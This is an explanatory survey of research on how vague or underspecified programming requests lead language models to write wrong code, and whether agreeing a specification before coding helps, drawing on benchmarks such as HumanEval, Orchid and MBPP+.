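# Vague specifications and wrong code from language models, and whether agreeing a specification first helps

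## What counts as a code hallucination and what specification-first iteration means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. These programs can run without an error message and still not do what the user wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". A typical model writes a program that keeps one copy of each number, so the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. The program has no bug in the usual sense, because it follows a reasonable reading of the request, but the user meant the other one.

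This example alone doesn't show that language models write wrong code because people ask vaguely, or that fewer programs come out wrong if the model and the user agree on a specification before the model writes any code. Cases like this can suggest both claims, but a model can also get a clear request wrong, and an agreed specification can leave out the same detail the request did.

Intent is what the person wants the program to do, whether or not they have written it down. The requirement is the text the model receives. A specification states explicitly what the program must do, in prose, structured clauses, tests or logical conditions. A requirement is ambiguous if it has two or more plausible readings that lead to different behaviour, as in the duplicates example. It is underspecified if it omits a detail that affects the program's behaviour. A misreading occurs when the requirement is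 clear but the model misinterprets it.

### How a requirement becomes code, and how tests grade it

A language model writes code one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the requirement and the code so far. The software then picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or, in "greedy decoding", always the most probable. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They gave it the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, then sampled tokens until the model began something new, such as another function. Current assistants add to this basic procedure, for example with training on instructions, reasoning before the answer and tools for running code. But nothing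 in the basic procedure makes the model stop at a gap in the requirement. It still has to produce a next token, so it fills the gap with whatever its training makes likely.

Researchers usually grade generated code by running it against tests the model has not seen. Each test supplies an input and checks the output. HumanEval, a benchmark built by Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests to each problem and, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), far fewer wrong programs pass it.

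The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs for the same problem passes every test. Chen and colleagues generate n programs per problem, count the c programs that pass, and average the following quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. If a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 4 pass, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, about 67%. For k = 1 the formula simplifies to c/n, which is 40% here. If all 10 programs pass on another problem, pass@1 averages 70% over the two problems. Many studies generate only one program per problem, so pass@1 is the share of problems solved.

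A failed test shows that the program and the test disagree, but not why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced specific implementation details, and in 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed. The shares for the whole benchmark are probably lower, because the engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had trouble solving.

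A model can also pass such a test by remembering details that the task leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning shows that it remembered a missing parameter from the project's release notes. When a requirement has gaps, hidden tests therefore partly measure whether the model guessed or remembered what the test writer intended.

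### What researchers call a hallucination

In research on text, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that its source does not support. Researchers also apply the word to code, but they do not agree on what it covers. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest definition, which includes code that does not parse, crashes, misses a corner case, is insecure, or merely contains dead lines. The definition in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) is nearly as broad, covering code that fails to run and code that runs but departs from the stated requirements. Under definitions this broad, "hallucination" means little more than "wrong code", so counting hallucinations cannot isolate the effect of vague specifications.

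Under narrower definitions, a hallucination must involve something made up. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, require that the code rely on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements. Yet their categories also include a bubble sort where the user asked for a merge sort, and they concede that it remains difficult to tell hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines hallucination against the facts about existing libraries, their interfaces and the context that the user supplied. It excludes syntax errors, which it treats as the equivalent of bad grammar. Only a small proportion of the studies gathered in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) name hallucination as the cause of the bugs they report, perhaps because its definition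 is so unsettled.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a code hallucination as an explicit conflict in meaning between the code and an established fact, which may come from the requirement, the surrounding code or general knowledge. The conflict has to be visible without a chain of reasoning. In one example, the task specifies a number sequence whose second term is 3. A program that sets this term to 1 contains a hallucination, whereas one that uses the right formula but reads a term it has not yet computed contains only a logical error.

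Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, distinguish hallucinations from errors differently. They ask whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it depends on. They call a wrong boundary in a sorting routine an error because it can be fixed this way. Code that imports a module nobody ever published can't be, since the import itself has to be removed.

These definitions classify the same faulty programs differently. The papers state some of these classifications, and the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

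| Faulty program | Lee and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | Hallucination | Error | Error |
| Sorts wrongly because of a boundary slip | Hallucination | Error | Error |
| Returns "OK" where the requirement fixes "SUCCESS" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Error, unless the answer claims to comply |
| Imports a library that does not exist | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
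| Removes duplicates in the sense the user did not mean | Unclear | Neither | Neither |

The duplicates program matters most here. It contradicts the user's unstated intent, but not the requirement, any library or mathematics. The narrower definitions therefore exclude the kind of error that leads people to complain about vague requests, and counts of hallucinations will tend to miss it.

### Conflicts with a clear requirement

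Liu and colleagues found that 39.6% of hallucinations in generated code conflict with the requirement, which seems at first to support the complaint. They took the 164 HumanEval problems and 460 functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real Python and Java projects, and had five models write one program for each. The models were CodeLlama-7B, two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two experts labelled 500 of the resulting 3,120 programs to draw up a codebook, and ten programmers then labelled the rest, with two people on every program. They found 1,212 hallucinated snippets in 1,134 programs. Another 34.9% of the snippets conflicted with general or project knowledge, mostly about libraries, and 25.5% were internally inconsistent, for instance because they used undefined variables. Of the 1,962 programs that failed, 899 contained no hallucinations.

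Code can conflict with a requirement only if the requirement is definite enough to contradict. In one of the published examples, the task states that `register_value` is a key in a dictionary, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B uses it as a value. That sentence was already clear, so clearer wording would hardly have helped. The 39.6% mostly measures misreadings like this one, and it does not show that vagueness caused them.

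Liu and colleagues also labelled causes, allowing several per case. They traced 80.86% of the cases to the model itself, 26.24% to missing domain knowledge and only 1.90% to an ambiguous or incomplete requirement, such as "merging two integer lists", which could mean joining the lists or adding them element by element. The last figure may understate how much vagueness matters, because the labellers blamed the model whenever the prompt showed no obvious flaw. Benchmark tasks also often include worked examples, which people seldom type into a chat window, and the definition had already excluded programs like the one for duplicates. Better wording seemed to help where the wording was at fault. The team rewrote four such HumanEval prompts, and only one still led to a hallucination, but four prompts and one very small model are limited evidence.

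DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the five models, had the fewest hallucinations. Behaviour that contradicts the requirement was only its third most common kind, while mistakes about libraries and the project made up a larger share of its hallucinations than of any other model's. Later models may show the same pattern, because better reasoning seems to help a model use the text it has but cannot supply a code base it has never seen.

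### Errors that a clearer request need not prevent

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that a model cannot satisfy as they stand. Some contain contradictory constraints, some ask for an algorithm that a theorem rules out, and many name a package that does not exist. The team tested 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from 2023 to 2026. The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of these requests are explicit, so vagueness did not mislead the models. The models were also given 91 solvable requests and wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 attempts, so their general reluctance to refuse does not look like sensible restraint.

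The rate of hallucination on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. On plausible but non-existent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The study included no closed commercial model, so these rates may not apply to the strongest systems. In 19% of the hallucinations, the model's response included a warning that the thing might not exist or might be impossible but still provided the code, which is a reason to pause before coding. Dasu and colleagues suggest that tools check whether a task is feasible before requesting an implementation.

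Models also invent package names even when the prompt contains no false name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, almost 40,000 programming questions each and looked up every package name in the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. An attacker can register such a name and publish malware under it for developers to install. Looking up the name in the registry catches the mistake, but describing the task more fully may not.

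Such rates depend heavily on what counts as a hallucination. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a rate of 22.23% for Rust packages, but nearly half of the names counted belong to real parts of the standard library that the models referred to wrongly.

### Three ways to agree on a specification first

Apart from impossible tasks and invented packages, agreeing a specification first has to address two different problems. The model may have misread a requirement that contains the answer, in which case it may find the answer by rereading. Or the requirement may leave out information that is in the user's head, the code base or somebody's tests, which the model can't recover by rereading.

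*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much missing details can matter. One of its tasks asks for a function that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours", without giving the hours or how far apart the suggested times should be. The 72 participants wrote their programs with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. Some started straight away. Others first filled in a light template with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest filled in a more demanding template that also required them to specify forbidden behaviour, edge cases, tie-breaking and conditions that must always hold. Compared with starting straight away, the light template cut failures on hidden tests by 8.7% and the demanding one by 47.2%.

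This suggests that tidying up what the text already contains helps little, but making somebody decide the open points helps a lot. The measured effect may be inflated, because Onagh and Nayebi created the gaps deliberately and the demanding template prompted for much the same kinds of rule that their tests checked. The participants also wrote the specifications themselves, so the result shows how much explicit content helps, but not whether a model can elicit it.

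Specification-first iteration tries to get that content, or at least a correct reading, by repeatedly stating, checking and correcting the specification before writing code. *BeSpec* (2026) uses the term "specification alignment" for much the same aim. When the document stays in the project to guide a coding agent, developers call this spec-driven development. Versions of this loop differ in who or what checks the specification.

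A model can restate the task in its own words, without input from the user, and then generate code with that restatement in view. *SpecCoder* (2026) trains a model to work in this order because going straight to code may overlook constraints and edge cases. Since the user adds no information, the model can correct a misreading but can only guess at what the prompt leaves out. Restating the task can also make the code less accurate. When Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B explain each HumanEval task before coding, programs with hallucinations fell from 30 to 16 in a sample of 115, but pass@1 dropped from 61.59% to 54.27%. All 17 programs that newly failed had been free of hallucinations before. The researchers attribute the drop to the small model's weak reasoning, which lets an early mistake grow over several steps, so a current model might well avoid it.

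The user can take part by confirming or correcting the restatement, or by answering clarification questions that the model asks to obtain missing information. This lets the user's intent shape the specification. Lahiri holds that only the user can serve as the oracle for a specification, because nobody else knows what it should contain. Taking part requires the user's attention, and approving a long restatement without reading it carefully confirms very little.

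A computer can also check the interpretation if someone turns it into an example or a condition that the candidate program must satisfy. For the duplicates, one example is enough, such as requiring the program to return 1, 3, 4 from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The check's value depends on where the expected answer comes from. An answer from the user reflects what the user wants, but if the model derives the answer from its own misreading, a program based on the same misreading will pass. The TiCoder system, which Lahiri describes, therefore combines execution with user confirmation. The model generates tests on which its candidate programs give different results, the user accepts or rejects each test, and the system discards the programs that fail the accepted ones.

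## How an ambiguous requirement becomes a wrong program

The request to remove duplicates meets a condition for ambiguity that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Requirement Ambiguity on LLM-based Function-Level Code Generation*, state formally. Let I(R) be the set of plausible readings of a requirement R, and let F_a(x) be the correct output for input x under reading a. The requirement is ambiguous for coding only if I(R) contains two readings, a and b, with

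F_a(x) ≠ F_b(x) for at least one input x.

A sentence that a linguist could parse in two ways therefore doesn't count if both parses lead to the same behaviour.

One task, adapted from HumanEval, asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers and keeps the remaining elements in order. This could mean removing every number that occurs more than once, or keeping the first copy of each number and removing the rest. For the list [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the first reading gives [1, 3, 5] and the second gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The original HumanEval text asks for the removal of all elements that occur more than once, so the hidden tests expect [1, 3, 5], and a program that correctly implements the second reading fails them.

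The two programs give the same output on a list without repeats. The condition requires only one input on which their outputs differ, and a user who never tries such an input won't notice which reading the model took. The formula also does not specify who decides whether a reading is plausible, which matters a good deal for the experiments.

### Four sources of ambiguity

Yang and colleagues built the Orchid benchmark by rewriting clear coding tasks to make them ambiguous. They distinguish four types of ambiguity, taken from earlier research on software requirements.

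Lexical ambiguity comes from a single word with more than one meaning. One rewritten task asks for the strings in a list that contain a given "pattern", which can mean a literal piece of text or a regular expression, a compact notation for describing sets of strings. Suppose the pattern is `a*` and the strings are "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b". A literal search looks for the letter a followed by an asterisk and returns an empty list. As a regular expression, `a*` means any number of a's, including none. A function that requires the whole string to match returns the first three strings. The sample code in the paper accepts a match anywhere in the string, so it would also return "b".

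A requirement is syntactically ambiguous when its words are clear but its grammar allows more than one reading. "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" leaves open whether "it" is the sorted list or the original. For the input [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1], the first reading gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and the second might give [4, 3, 1, 2, 5]. The second reading is a bit strained because it makes the sorting pointless.

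Semantic ambiguity occurs when a whole phrase has more than one meaning. For example, "duplicate occurrences" can mean every copy of a repeated number or only the extra copies.

The fourth type, vagueness, is what the previous section called underspecification, in which the text omits a detail. One Orchid task is to return the product of the digits of a positive integer, whereas the HumanEval original specifies only the odd digits. For 3526, the original gives 3 × 5 = 15 and the Orchid version gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 180. With the first three types, a careful reader can find the rival readings in the text, but here nothing hints that a word is missing, and it is doubtful whether "odd digits only" is a plausible reading.

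### Why one program has to bet on one reading

A programmer who receives an unclear request can ask about it, but a model that answers with code has to choose one interpretation, because the function returns one output for each input. How often the model chooses the intended interpretation depends on how people use the unclear phrase.

Take a request for the items "filtered by" a threshold, which could mean the items above it or the items that don't exceed it. Suppose that 60% of the people who write this want the items above the threshold and 40% want the others. Suppose also that the model codes either version perfectly and that its own odds for the two readings are the same 60 to 40. If it always takes the likelier reading, it satisfies 60% of the users. If it samples a reading according to its odds, it succeeds only when its choice happens to coincide with the user's:

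0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52%.

No rule for picking a single reading does better than 60%, because the text is identical in both cases. A model that codes better has the same limit. To exceed it, the model needs information about which kind of user it has, from an example, the surrounding project or the user's answer to a question.

Sampling several programs improves the score. The chance that at least one matches the intent is 76% with two sampled programs and 100% with one program for each reading, but someone still has to choose between them. This is a reason to look at pass@1 when studying ambiguity, since pass@5 assumes that somebody picks the right program out of five.

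A model can also choose a reading more or less often than users intend it. On a benchmark, the tests for each task check one intended reading. If the model has a 5% chance of choosing that reading, it will fail the task 95% of the time, however reasonable its preferred reading is. The duplicates task is probably such a case for many models, because removing duplicates usually means keeping one copy.

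### Measuring the spread of readings

A researcher can estimate a model's odds by sampling many programs for the same requirement and running them all on the same inputs. Programs with identical outputs go into one group, even if their code looks quite different, and each group's share of the sample estimates the probability of that behaviour. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, summarise these shares with semantic entropy. With p_g as the share of group g and logarithms to base 2, it is

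H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g.

The entropy is zero if all programs behave alike and one bit if they split evenly between two groups. For the 60–40 split, it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97 bits. Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the conflict rate, which is the share of program pairs that give different output for the same input. Two programs drawn at random from the 60–40 split conflict 48% of the time. The Orchid team drew five programs per model and task, which makes ten pairs. If three programs follow one reading and two the other, six of the ten pairs conflict. With so few pairs, the rate for a single task is coarse, and only averages over many tasks are very informative.

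Programs also conflict for reasons other than ambiguity. For example, a program that mishandles an empty list conflicts with a correct program based on the same reading of the requirement. On the original BigCodeBench tasks, which involve many library calls, 50.12% of the pairs of programs written by CodeLlama-34B conflict, and the model solves only 6% of the tasks. A high conflict rate alone therefore can't show whether the requirement is unclear or the model is bad at programming. Comparing conflict rates between the clear and ambiguous versions of the same task is more informative.

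*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) points out that if two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be incorrect. The share of program pairs that conflict on an input is therefore at most twice the share of programs that are wrong on it, so a conflict rate of 48% means that at least 24% of the programs are wrong there. In the threshold example, the true share of wrong programs is 40% or 60%, depending on what the user meant.

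Agreement among sampled programs, on the other hand, proves very little. Jia and colleagues, whose SpecFix system rewrites unclear requirements, describe a task that asks for the deletion of "repeating" connections in a graph. The ambiguity is the same as with the duplicates, but this requirement includes an example showing that every connection that occurs more than once must be deleted. They sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3. All 20 kept one copy of each connection, so the entropy was zero, and all 20 failed the example in the prompt. Since the example had resolved the ambiguity, the error was strictly speaking a misreading.

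### What the Orchid experiment found

Orchid contains 1,304 tasks, each rewritten in four variants, one for each type of ambiguity. The tasks come from the 164 problems of HumanEval+ and all 1,140 problems of BigCodeBench. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants, and a second agent based on the same model judged them and sent weak ones back for revision. Three of the researchers then checked the variants of 328 tasks by hand. The other 976 tasks, three quarters of the benchmark, had no detailed human check.

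The team tested six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 and compared their pass@1 on the original and the rewritten requirements. They report a mean drop of 7.22 percentage points and conclude that ambiguity hurts every model, and the most advanced ones most. The table shows each model's drops, averaged over the four types of ambiguity. "BigCodeBench, checked" covers the 164 BigCodeBench tasks that the researchers reviewed, and "unchecked" covers the other 976.

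| Model | Pass@1 on original HumanEval+ | Mean drop, HumanEval+ | Mean drop, BigCodeBench, checked | Mean drop, BigCodeBench, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 33.7% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69.2% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 7.8 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Claude-3.5 | 76.7% | 12.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

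On BigCodeBench, GPT-4 loses between 27 and 32 points whichever type of ambiguity the variant contains, while no other model loses more than about 10. Ambiguity is unlikely to have such an even effect, since syntactic variants barely affect the other models on the checked tasks. GPT-4's conflict rate on the same tasks rose by 9 points, about as much as the rates of Claude-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-Coder, so its uncertainty about what the tasks meant does not seem unusual. A fault in the test run, such as an error in extracting the code from GPT-4's answers, would explain the pattern better, though Yang and colleagues report none.

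These eight results strongly affect the headline figure. The 72 published differences average 7.19 points, close to the reported 7.22, but without GPT-4 the mean is 4.2. Claude-3.5's loss of 31.1 points on syntactic variants of HumanEval+ is also odd, since the other five models lose between 1.6 and 3.8. Excluding that result as well lowers the mean to 3.8.

The claim that stronger models suffer most looks doubtful too. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the second-best score on the original HumanEval+ tasks, and its score fell the least. Weak models also start with lower scores, which limits how many points they can lose. CodeLlama solves 6.2% of the checked BigCodeBench tasks, so it could never drop by 29 points. It lost about 19% of its starting score there, while the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 lost about 10%.

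The consistency results are more convincing. On HumanEval+, the conflict rate doubled from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4, and rose from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 5.67% to 22.07% for Qwen-2.5-Coder, but only from 16.83% to 21.16% for Claude-3.5. On BigCodeBench, it rose for every model tested except CodeLlama, whose programs already disagreed about half the time. With the same sampling settings, the same model produced programs that behaved less consistently when the text was less definite, as the account of competing readings predicts.

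A drop of about 4 points is still surprisingly small. If every variant were a 60–40 case, the models would lose about 40% of their solved tasks. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 81.2% to an average of 75.0% on HumanEval+. If it codes equally well once it has the right reading, it must have found that reading about 92% of the time. Some variants probably have one reading that nearly everyone would choose. Others retain clues outside the rewritten sentence. In the "pattern" task, the function is still called `filter_by_substring`, which largely indicates the intended meaning. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so models may remember what its tasks require.

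Other features of the design make the measured drop larger. The team removed the input-output examples from the requirements before rewriting them. The original duplicates task includes an example that would have resolved the ambiguity in the rewritten sentence. Variants such as the product of the digits omit information that no reader could guess, so failures on them show little about how well a model handles competing readings.

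### Other experiments, including newer models

How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how researchers degrade the task descriptions. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) also rewrote the HumanEval tasks, and GPT-4 fell from 73.8% to 34.8% on their ambiguous versions. That is a drop of 39 points, compared with about 8 on Orchid's versions of the same tasks. Across all seven models in the study, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points with ambiguous descriptions and 22 with incomplete ones.

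The difference seems to come partly from what counts as ambiguous. One of the ambiguous descriptions used by Larbi and colleagues, based on a task about the volume of a triangular prism, refers to a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". The model given this description computed the area of a triangle. The description is more obscure than ambiguous, because it has a single meaning that is hard to recognise. Larbi and colleagues also concede that some of the drop may come from memorisation, since a model that has seen a famous task in training may fail on any unfamiliar wording of it, even a clear one.

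In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, the newest being GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Deleting one constraint from a HumanEval task lowered scores by 11.8 points on average, and by 9.7 points for each of the two newest models. But replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones, while keeping every constraint, also lowered scores by 7.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4's score barely changed when only the description was reworded, but it fell by 7.3 points when the function's name changed too. Much of the loss on HumanEval may therefore come from the absence of familiar cues, and studies that only compare a rewritten task with its original can't separate this from the effect of ambiguity.

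The same deletions had almost no net effect on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, where the average loss was 0.9 points. A contest problem typically states its rules in prose, lists the input limits, describes the format and works through examples, so a detail deleted in one place often survives in another. Gains also offset some of the losses. After the deletion of a constraint, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 problems it had solved before and solved 54 it had failed. In one problem about the shortest route through a set of cities, removing the upper limit on road lengths led a model to switch from a wrong algorithm to the right one. Akli and colleagues argue that such details can trigger a memorised but unsuitable solution. This may explain some cases, but almost any change to a prompt can make a model write a different program, so some of the improvements are probably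 luck.

Even on contest problems, models score lower when a missing detail can't be reliably inferred from the rest of the text. For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators deleted only such details from LiveCodeBench problems. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 7.8 to 19.8 points lower than with the full text, even though they were free to ask questions.

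*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. It uses existing sets of rewritten tasks from three benchmarks, including MBPP+, a set of 378 beginner-level Python problems. The table gives pass@1 for the original and rewritten text.

| Model | MBPP+, ambiguous | HumanEval+, underspecified | LiveCodeBench, underspecified |
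|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7% → 44.0% | 92.9% → 87.9% | 30.8% → 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.8% → 36.4% | 84.1% → 71.4% | 28.1% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% → 39.0% | 68.0% → 61.2% | 37.0% → 34.4% |

Newer models still have this problem. All three lose more than 35 points on MBPP+. They lose much less on the other two benchmarks, which Richter and Papadakis attribute to the examples still in those task descriptions. The difference fits the betting argument, since an example can rule out a reading before the model writes code based on it.

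Further attempts hardly help on MBPP+. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 25 tries at each ambiguous task, the share of tasks with at least one correct program rose only from 44.0% to 52.1%. If the intended reading had even a 20% chance on each try, a model that codes it correctly would almost certainly produce a correct program within 25 tries. So for nearly half of the tasks, the model almost never writes code for the reading the test writer intended.

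Rewriting the tasks to make them unclear increased disagreement between programs on average, as in Orchid, but for at least half of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks, ten programs from the same model all behaved identically. Richter and Papadakis use the term "detrimental semantic collapse" for cases where a model's programs all behave the same way and are wrong. This affected 10% to 16% of the original MBPP+ tasks and 23% to 55% of the rewritten ones, depending on the model and on whether the text was ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In one of the original tasks, the program must return the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returns the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer, with decimals ignored.

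Always choosing the same reading doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In the 60–40 example, a model that always takes the likelier reading is right more often than one that samples. But its programs then show no disagreement to warn the user that the requirement is ambiguous. ClarifyGPT, an earlier system that asks the user a question when sampled programs disagree, would not ask one in these cases.

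Larger samples make the check stricter, but slowly. If ten programs agree, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model would behave differently no more than about 26% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering this limit below 1% would take about 300 programs per task, which for the 378 MBPP+ problems would raise the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about $1.30 to more than $391. And if training has left the model with only one interpretation of a phrase, all 300 programs will follow it, even if the user meant something else.

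## What writers leave out and what context the model lacks

People often leave details out of a request because it doesn't occur to them to mention them. Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of how to work out what a program should do, call this tacit knowledge. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that it lets people communicate without spelling everything out, provided both sides share an understanding of what they leave unsaid. Two developers who have maintained the same payroll system for years can agree on a change in one line. A model given the same line has probably learned the usual Python conventions from public code, but it lacks the company's rule for rounding overtime.

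*Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) discusses knowledge that customers have but don't pass on to the person collecting the requirements. Some customers keep it back for their own advantage, and some don't realise it is worth mentioning. Others try to explain it but can't put it into words, or don't know that they know it. Advice to write more detailed prompts therefore helps with details the user could list, but not with a habit the user no longer notices.

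Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about what a requirement means without realizing it. Neither side asks a question, because each has a reading that seems complete. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, lists pragmatic ambiguity alongside the lexical, syntactic and semantic types. In pragmatic ambiguity, the meaning of a sentence depends on its context, even if the words and grammar are clear.

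### The same sentence in two projects

Suppose a user asks for "a function that returns the longest string in a list". The sentence doesn't specify what should happen if the list is empty. In a project that follows Python's built-in `max`, the function should raise an error. In Jinja, a Python library that fills templates such as web pages with data, it should probably return a special "undefined" value instead. In simplified form, the two versions are:

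```python
# a project that follows Python's built-in max
def longest(items):
    return max(items, key=len)

# Jinja
def longest(environment, items):
    return max(items, key=len, default=environment.undefined())
```

In Jinja, the first version could let an empty list stop a whole page from rendering. The second version could leave a missing value in the other project unnoticed until much later.

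The Jinja convention comes from *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes RepoNorm, a system that searches a project for written and unwritten rules. RepoNorm inferred the convention from the behaviour of `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`, which all return the undefined value for an empty list. Its initial hypothesis was that every Jinja function that reduces a list to one value does this, but `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. It therefore narrowed the rule to functions that select an element, which would include `longest`. A model that had read only `sum` might have applied the wrong convention to `longest`.

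Written rules vary between projects too. Django and Flask are both Python web frameworks, but Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a code change, and Flask forbids one. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects. Only 12 of these rules resembled a rule in another project, so knowing other projects' rules is a poor substitute for reading a project's own documentation.

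### Hallucinations in existing projects

*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how models cope with missing project context. The team had six models each write ten programs for each of the 230 Python tasks in CoderEval, 13,800 in total. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and five open models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, all far weaker than current ones. The models received only a function's description and opening line, although more than 70% of the functions in popular open-source projects depend on code elsewhere. Annotators compared the programs with the original code and classified the hallucinations.

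They found that 43.53% of the hallucinations conflicted with the task requirement, 31.91% with general knowledge, mostly about programming interfaces, and 24.56% with the project. Like the 39.6% in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, the 43.53% doesn't measure vagueness. In one published example, the task calls for local time in a given time zone, but the model's code doesn't use it.

The conflicts with the project are better evidence of missing context. One task depended on the project function `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, but the model called `generate_default_schema()`, which does not exist. A user could hardly have prevented this by describing the task more clearly, unless the description included the function's name.

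Zhang and colleagues name four likely causes of hallucinations: flawed training data, poor understanding of what the user intends, missing or outdated knowledge, and too little awareness of the project. They illustrate these causes but don't count how many hallucinations each one explains. They also tested whether extra context helps by adding ten fragments of project code to each prompt. Pass@1 rose from 10.40% to 12.61% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 2.17% to 5.22% for CodeLlama. All six models improved, but the best one still failed more than 87% of the time. The retrieval method was crude because it chose fragments that shared words with the task description and could easily miss the function the program needed. Current coding agents can search the project themselves.

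### How often models guess a missing detail

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often a model meets requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20, mostly with a language model as judge. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of the answers met it.

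The models guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements, but the rate varied widely by type. They guessed 70.7% of formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% of those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. None of the three tasks involves writing code, so these rates may not apply to programming. If they do, the lower rate is probably the better guide, because many of the details missing from a programming request concern special cases like the empty list.

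Models also met unstated requirements less consistently across versions than stated ones. When the team switched between versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3, 5.9% of the unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A user who relies on a model's defaults may therefore get different behaviour after an update, even with the same prompt.

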